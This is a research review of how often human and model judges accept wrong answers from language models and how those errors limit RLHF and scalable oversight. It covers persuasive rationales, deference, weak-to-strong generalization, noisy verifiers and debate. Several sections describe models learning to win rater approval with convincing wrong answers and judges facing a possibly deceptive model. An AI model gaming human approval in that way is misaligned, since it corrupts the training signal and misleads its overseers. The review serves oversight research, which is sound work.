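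People would probably find a model's error harder to catch if they tend to make the same error themselves. A judge who doubts the model's conclusion that Mary has an ace will work through the premises again. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model, the judge will wrongly confirm the answer. Rechecking would more easily expose a random slip, since the judge is unlikely to repeat it.

Richardson and colleagues did not test whether people notice these errors, because no judges took part in their experiment. When they reversed the order of the premises, between 20% and 88% of a model's fallacies turned into correct answers. People's reasoning also depends on the order of premises. A judge might therefore expose errors by rearranging the premises and then asking the model again or reworking the problem.

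*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to showing what happens when people tend to make the same mistake as the model. It used questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. Participants who saw a model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones, a truth advantage of −11 points. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judge accuracy would be 44.5%, which is below chance.

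Participants were also more confident when the model was wrong, and spent less time on the question (53 seconds against 63). The researchers warn that these results probably reflect their choice of questions and should not be generalised. The results still show that, when a mistake is shared, people can readily accept it without a rationale to support it. The experiment did not examine how often a stronger model's errors fall on questions like these.

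Something similar happens when models check answers. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images, without knowing which model had produced each answer. Every model was more inclined to accept its own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how deceptive each model's errors were in general. At those odds, a model that accepted 30% of other models' errors would accept about 50% to 79% of its own. The effect on people is likely to be smaller, because a person and a model have less in common than two copies of the same model.

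### Explanations for wrong exam answers

In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) varied the size of both the model that wrote a rationale and the model that read it. They used GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). All the readers were models, so the results are not direct evidence about human judges.

The questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered mathematics, statistics, psychology and computer science. The explainer was given a wrong answer, told that the answer had already been proven correct, and asked to justify it. This resembles a model defending a mistake it hasn't recognised, although a capable model could often tell that the answer was wrong. When the answer was right, the explainer was told that it had already been proven wrong and asked to explain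 why.

The reader first judged each answer without an explanation, then again with one. The deception rate is the share of the reader's initially correct judgements that became incorrect, averaged over right and wrong answers. Heitkoetter and colleagues show the rates for each pair of models only in charts, but report how the rates varied with ability.

All four models were easily misled. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%. More capable readers resisted slightly better, with an average correlation of −0.62 between the deception rate and the reader's ability relative to the explainer's.

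The tests on the two smallest readers also give acceptance rates:

| Reader | Wrong answers accepted without an explanation | Wrong answers accepted with an explanation in favour | Right answers accepted without an explanation | Right answers accepted with an explanation against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 75.9% | 96.3% | 77.2% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 35.5% | 84.4% | 47.2% | 2.8% |

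The larger reader accepted a smaller share of wrong answers (F), but an explanation raised its F by 49 points, compared with 20 for the smaller reader. The smaller reader already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers, so its F had little room to rise. Even without an explanation, it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Larger explainers were not more deceptive. More capable explainers initially had lower deception rates, with a correlation of −0.87. This was partly because GPT-3.5, the most capable of the four models, often failed to argue for the assigned conclusion. The researchers labelled 480 explanations by hand and found that GPT-3.5 refused 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.2% to 5.5% for the Llama models. Without the refusals, the correlation weakened to −0.46, with an uncertainty of 0.26. Four models are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

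The experiment is also a poor test of persuasive writing. For the smallest Llama model, the bare statement "this answer is correct" or "this answer is incorrect" was more deceptive than any model's explanation. The bare statement misled GPT-3.5 much less, so its errors depended more on what the explanations contained. The prompt told every reader that the explanation justified the answer, and required them to reply "true" or "false" without reasoning.

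These results seem to conflict with *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues found that model judges accepted far more wrong solutions from stronger solvers. But those solvers made their own mistakes, whereas Heitkoetter and colleagues assigned the wrong answers. The pattern Zhou and colleagues found held when they added Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and when they changed the judges' prompt. Judges also accepted nearly all right answers from the strongest solvers.

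The two experiments suggest that model judges find a stronger model's ordinary errors harder to reject mainly because of which mistakes it makes, not because it is better at defending any given falsehood. This reading is tentative because the models and prompts differed, but it fits the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, in which a small open model, OLMo2-7B, often wrote the rationales that helped model judges most.

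### How often people find errors in a model's reasoning

Researchers have measured directly how well people detect errors by planting mistakes in reasoning that a model wrote, so they know exactly what a reader should have found. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote reasoning about whether the behaviour in a pictured scene was morally acceptable. The researchers then removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each participant read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

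| Change to the reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

About six people in ten missed an omission, and their agreement with the verdict barely fell. Some of those who reported an error were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported one in reasoning that had none. When Park and colleagues gave models the same task, the models also caught contradictions and inventions much more reliably than omissions, so a model assistant might not help people notice omissions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models. Human consultants in the story experiments had similarly misled judges by leaving out the decisive passage.

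Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors. Phrases such as "without doubt" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 40% of readers would normally notice an error, roughly 29% would notice it with confident wording. The wording had no significant effect on agreement or on how much people said they trusted the model, so a developer who surveyed users about trust would not have seen that they had become less careful.

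Moral questions rarely have an undisputed answer, so these figures measure how well people spot flawed reasoning, not how often they accept a wrong answer. Participants also did not have to point to the error, and some may have reported something other than the error.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked fifty people recruited through university classes to identify the exact step of any error in solutions to arithmetic, general knowledge and logic problems. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and each was presented in six formats. All the original solutions were correct, but the researchers planted a single error in some of them, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

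| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan followed by its solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
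| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format was a plan followed by its solution, but participants missed more than 40% of the errors in it. They also raised false alarms more than twice as often as with plain reasoning. A change of format could therefore make a model's mistakes harder to find, even if users preferred the new format and the model's ability stayed the same.

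The exact percentages are less certain. Each participant checked one problem in six formats, so each format received at most 50 judgements, split between correct and altered reasoning. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and participants knew they were looking for errors. They also saw the same problem both with and without the error, so the correct versions could have helped them find the mistake. Ordinary users do not have that advantage. The 95.5% for plain reasoning is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

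Each experiment used only one model, GPT-4V in one and GPT-5 in the other, so neither shows whether people miss more errors as models improve. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. An editor who changes one step of a correct solution leaves the rest intact, so the changed step can contradict the steps around it. When a strong model makes its own mistake, the later steps may follow from it, leaving no contradiction to notice.

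Experts who grade proofs see models' own errors, but usually under much better conditions than an ordinary judge. In the benchmark by Schmitt and colleagues, the mathematician who wrote each problem also graded the solutions, without knowing which model had produced them. In a small check, different graders agreed on the overall score about 90% of the time, though they sometimes disagreed about how much of a proof was sound. Agreement is only an indirect sign of accuracy, because two graders can overlook the same error.

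For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled models' proofs as correct or incorrect and had to justify each verdict in writing. They marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing the judges a list of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The judges reported that this made them faster and considerably better at detecting errors, which suggests that they had been missing some before. The lists could also steer judges towards the model's opinion, so the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini before and after the change. They did not provide the lists in experiments where a model judge had selected the proofs.

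## The limit this sets on human feedback as a training signal

A wrong answer that a rater accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so training on approval can make a model more accurate only if raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

### The reward for a right answer

Suppose a rater approves or rejects each answer, and the model earns 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. If q is the share of answers that are right, then

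average reward = qT + (1 − q)F.

When a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, its expected reward rises from F to T. The truth advantage, T − F, is therefore also the strength of the training signal.

Raters in RLHF often choose between two answers instead of approving one. The same difference applies if they judge each answer separately and choose at random when the verdicts agree. They accept only the right answer with probability T(1 − F) and only the wrong one with probability F(1 − T), and subtracting the second from the first gives T − F.

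The table uses the values of F that Wen and colleagues measured before and after training with their task-specific reward. In that experiment, the model mostly lacked the information to answer correctly. The results are illustrative and assume that T stays at 0.75 and that half of the answers are right, so the wrong share of approved answers is F / (T + F).

| | F = 0.41 | F = 0.651 |
|---|---|---|
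| Gain from replacing a wrong answer with a right one (T − F) | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 35% | 46% |

The signal shrinks by about 70%. A developer would need about 11 times as many ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones by their approval rates with the same statistical confidence. If the developer trained a new model only on the approved answers, nearly half of those answers would be wrong.

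A T of 0.75 is a generous assumption. About half of the answers in that experiment were right. Applying the accuracy formula to the judges' error rates gives a T − F of roughly 0.14 before training and −0.17 after it. If developers had used those final verdicts as the reward signal, they would have rewarded the model more for wrong answers than for right ones.

When people approve wrong answers as often as right ones, training on their approval no longer favours right answers. When they approve wrong answers more often, the model gains approval by replacing right answers with wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, for example, people approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

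A low T weakens the signal as much as a high F does, and T may be low when a right answer is hard to justify. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that must argue for the word most likely to come next in a document. The model may identify that word from many small statistical patterns that it cannot explain, while a less likely word is easier to defend. Training for persuasiveness could then favour the less likely word. They raise this as a problem for debate, but it applies equally to a single model whose answers need a rater's approval.

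### When errors slow training and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how T − F affects a whole training run. They analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If p is the probability that the model answers wrongly, their equation for how p changes over time is

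dp/dt = −η × (T − F) / σ × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

If T is larger than F, p falls towards zero. If the two are equal, p drifts without direction, and if F is larger, p rises until the model is always wrong. As long as T is larger, a checker's errors slow training but don't change where it ends. In the illustration above, with half of the answers right, raising F from 0.41 to 0.651 would slow learning to about a third of its speed.

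Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when T − F was positive and fell when it was negative.

Taken at face value, the result implies that a judge only slightly better than chance would be good enough, given sufficient training, but the equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. It also describes only the direction of learning at a given moment, and Rad and colleagues note that T and F may change during training. If training makes wrong answers more convincing, a signal that starts out positive can disappear.

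An average F can also hide the wrong answers that matter most. Suppose judges accept 90% of one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the model's errors, and about 36% of the rest. F is then 0.41. With T at 0.75, a right answer earns more reward on average than a typical wrong one but less than one of the convincing kind. Training might first improve accuracy and later replace right answers with convincing wrong ones, unless the model also finds right answers that judges accept at least 90% of the time. The long-run result depends on how the most convincing wrong answers a model can write compare with its most convincing right ones.

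The equation also implies that p stays at 1 if a model never produces the right answer to a question, because even a perfect judge has no right answer to reward.

### Nine raters in place of one

Developers can ask several people to rate each answer and take the majority verdict. The next table shows the results for nine raters, assuming that they decide independently and that the chance of acceptance doesn't vary among right answers or among wrong ones.

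| | Accepted by one rater | Accepted by a majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, T = 0.75 | 75% | 95% |
| Wrong answer, F = 0.41 | 41% | 29% |
| Wrong answer, F = 0.651 | 65% | 83% |

When F starts at 0.41, voting almost doubles the signal, from 0.34 to 0.66. When F starts at 0.651, voting raises the signal only from 0.10 to 0.12, because a majority vote amplifies the more common verdict and most raters in this case accept the wrong answer. With many more raters, the majority would accept nearly every answer, right or wrong, and the signal would disappear.

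A developer could avoid this by using the raters' average approval instead of a majority vote. With enough independent raters, right answers would average about 75% approval and wrong ones about 65%, so a cut-off at 70% would separate them almost perfectly.

That remedy depends on all wrong answers being equally convincing. Suppose instead that 41% of wrong answers fool every rater and the rest fool nobody. F is then 0.41 whether one person rates the answers or a thousand do, and no cut-off helps. Adding raters averages out random errors but not the errors they share. Real raters fall somewhere between these two cases. They share some errors because they read the same rationale, often under the same time limit and with similar gaps in their knowledge.

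A reward model pools verdicts in a similar way, so raters' occasional slips largely cancel out while their shared errors remain.

### Answering when sure and deferring otherwise

Raters' errors overlap most when they all defer to the model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and others, AAAI 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggested that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would explain the result more simply than people catching the model's mistakes by talking to it.

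The evidence comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. People sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.60 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. This is only indirect support, since people may also ask more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear for questions about QuALITY stories. People had too little time to read these stories, so they rarely knew an answer themselves.

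A judge who defers in this way can improve results for a while and still fail as oversight. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its judge knows the answers to 30, including 12 of the 40 the model gets wrong. The judge corrects those 12 errors and accepts the other 28, so together they get 72 right. F is 70% but T is 100%, so the judge's verdicts still provide a useful signal.

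Now suppose the model improves to 90 right answers, and the judge doesn't know the answers to any of the 10 questions the model still gets wrong. The judge accepts everything, so T and F are both 100% and approval carries no information about whether an answer is right. Together they get 90 right, the same as the model alone. This failure of oversight is easy to miss because overall accuracy has risen from 72% to 90%.

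The researchers then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that few participants would know the answers.

In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Half the participants also read a model-written argument for each answer before the conversation.

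| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Participants after the conversation, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants after the conversation, with the two arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants who had not read the arguments did significantly worse than the model, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. Those who had read them did about as well as the model. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments improved accuracy specifically when the model was wrong. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' finding that judges do better when they see an argument for each answer.

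Participants showed some resistance to wrong answers. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. But much of this resistance depended on the model's inconsistency. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant chose the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20, the model switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by questioning the model in different ways. The researchers expect that looking for contradictions will fail against a model that defends its mistakes consistently.

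The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and explanation. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

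Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. These averages do not determine F, but if participants without the list accepted 90% of the right answers, their 74% accuracy means they also accepted 74% of the wrong ones.

Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence grew more when it was right. Some said they took finding nothing to contradict the model as a sign that it was right. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second group of recruits, who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. The lists of suggested questions gave limited help, since experts thought that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's wrong answers would point a non-expert in the right direction.

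A separate group of ten people did the research without help from a model and were right 73% of the time. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but its two best members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

Neither experiment compared stronger and weaker models on the same task. The claim that deference becomes a bigger problem as models improve is therefore inferred from the reanalysis rather than measured. The inference is plausible because a judge can correct a model only by knowing something the model doesn't or by finding a fault in its reasoning, and better models give the judge fewer chances to do either.

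### Learning more than the labels contain

A model trained on faulty verdicts does not necessarily learn the faults. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. They measured success as

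share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here "student" is the large model's accuracy after training on the faulty labels, "supervisor" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student is 75%, the large model has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

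| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Typically about half for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Nearly 80%, with an extra reward for confident predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Higher, with models of intermediate size as stepping stones |
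| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | 10 to 20 points more, after extra training on the replies without their ratings |

In almost every case, the student outperformed its supervisor. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the large model's initial training, which has already taught it most of what it needs for the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. A small model's mistakes can also be hard for the large one to copy. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement.

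However, the students did learn some of the mistakes. When the gap in size was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. The extra reward for confidence helped because it let the student keep a prediction that differed from the label.

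Predicting people's preferences is the task closest to RLHF, and it had the weakest results. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

### Labels with systematic errors

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of mistake in the labels, using simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. In one test, the supervisor used some of the features that the student could see, so the student could reproduce its mistakes and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another test, they replaced these mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels.

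The next experiment added random mistakes to the labels of the supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy but did little better. It had filtered out the random mistakes and kept the systematic ones, much as a large pool of raters would.

In a more extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's opinion into each question, so the student could copy it. Plain training recovered almost none of the gap, down from about 20% on the original tasks. Training with the extra reward for confidence recovered about 5%, down from about 80%.

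Human judges' mistakes about convincing rationales are likely to be systematic in this sense. If raters tend to accept confident prose or invented statistics, a capable model can learn to recognise both. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think, so a student model may find human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. They also warn that their large models had probably read human discussions of similar tasks, so knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels.

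The experiment also leaves out the part of RLHF in which the model is trained to win approval. The supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, and the student had no influence on which mistakes the supervisor made. In RLHF, the model can move towards answers that raters or a reward model misjudge. Burns and colleagues name this as an open question. A reward model might recover much of the gap on ordinary answers and still fail once a language model is trained to maximize its scores.

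Later theory has clarified when a student can surpass its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an earlier result with the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε),

where the disagreement is the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is an allowance for imperfect fit. The formula promises no improvement for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly. It does not mean that any disagreement is good, because proofs of this kind usually assume that the student is capable of representing the correct answers. They also don't explain why the student generally has to be larger than the supervisor.

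*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error. These limits imply that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that developers should avoid training the student for too long on the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall late in training, which fits the second condition.

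Supervisors and training examples can also share a misleading pattern, such as a link between a demographic group and an answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses this case mathematically and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. With persuasive rationales, this retraining would help only if the student were confident about what is true, and would make the student more biased if it were confident about what raters approve instead.

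*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) examines how to choose among several weak supervisors. A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so two equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in value. For human feedback, this suggests that developers should not select raters by accuracy alone. A rater who makes more mistakes but isn't misled by fluent writing could be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors follow a pattern the model can learn.

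### Tests and proofs in place of judges

Software can grade some tasks without a judge, by running a program on test cases or comparing a numerical answer with a key, and a persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the user intended.

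Automatic checks also make errors, but training can tolerate many of them if they are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to solve 374 short Python problems with three tests each. In a randomly chosen share of the groups of attempts, they swapped passes and failures in every test result. If a group is swapped with probability s, a correct result counts as correct with probability 1 − s and a wrong one with probability s, so T − F is 1 − 2s. They then scored the model on 90 new problems with accurate tests.

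| Share of groups with reversed results | T − F | Average score late in training, compared with accurate tests (0.890) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.60 or more | Within 1 point |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 0.40 | 2.0 points lower |
| 40% or more | 0.20 or less | Substantially lower |

Each condition had only three to six training runs, and the losses could be a few points larger than the table shows. The illustrative signal of 0.34 from the start of this section falls between the last two rows, and the weaker signal of 0.10 falls in the last row.

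Human verdicts would probably do worse than this comparison implies, because the experiment used an unusually harmless kind of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so it could not learn to exploit them. Reversing a whole group also keeps the comparison between attempts intact on average. When they reversed all the results of individual attempts instead, at a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 with accurate tests.

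They also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The model in training started at 0.487. Its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter checker, but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two checkers differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which kinds of error lowered the score.

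Checkers also differ in whether their errors lower T or raise F. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that model judges tend to accept wrong solutions, whereas rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones, for example because an answer has an unexpected form. A checker that rejects 30% of right answers but accepts no wrong ones, however convincing, still has a T − F of 0.70. In the study, a small language model rechecked the solutions that the rules had rejected. This can recover some right answers, but it also gives wrong ones a second chance to pass.

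Software tests can also have a high F if they cover too few cases, as with the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward. Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less complete as programming problems get harder, until passing them is almost no evidence that a program works. Many other tasks have no automatic check, including legal advice, most research reports and judgements about whether a plan is wise.

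### Help for judges

Assistance can lower F where people still have to judge. Besides using debate and training for legibility, developers can have a model write critiques that point out possible faults. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw such critiques.

Suppose critiques had the same effect on the judges with an F of 0.651, helping them catch 50% more wrong answers. Their catch rate would rise from about 35% to about 52%, which lowers F to 0.48. If T stayed at 0.75, the training signal would rise from 0.10 to 0.27. But T would fall if the critiques also persuaded judges to reject right answers. Recchia and colleagues caution that the tasks in these early experiments were fairly simple, and that critiques of harder work require expert knowledge.

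A model that can solve a problem may still be a poor critic. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* cites a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly wrong program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one. The paper also reports no known published experiment with human judges in which any form of assistance outperformed open consultancy, where a leading model defends its own answer. Open consultancy is the relevant comparison for a model that is usually right.

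*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a contest between a judge and a stronger, possibly deceptive model. According to *Confirmation bias*, the part on debate found that more capable judges won more often, while making the debaters more capable did not change how often judges won. But the questions were equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may have won more often just because they knew more of the answers.
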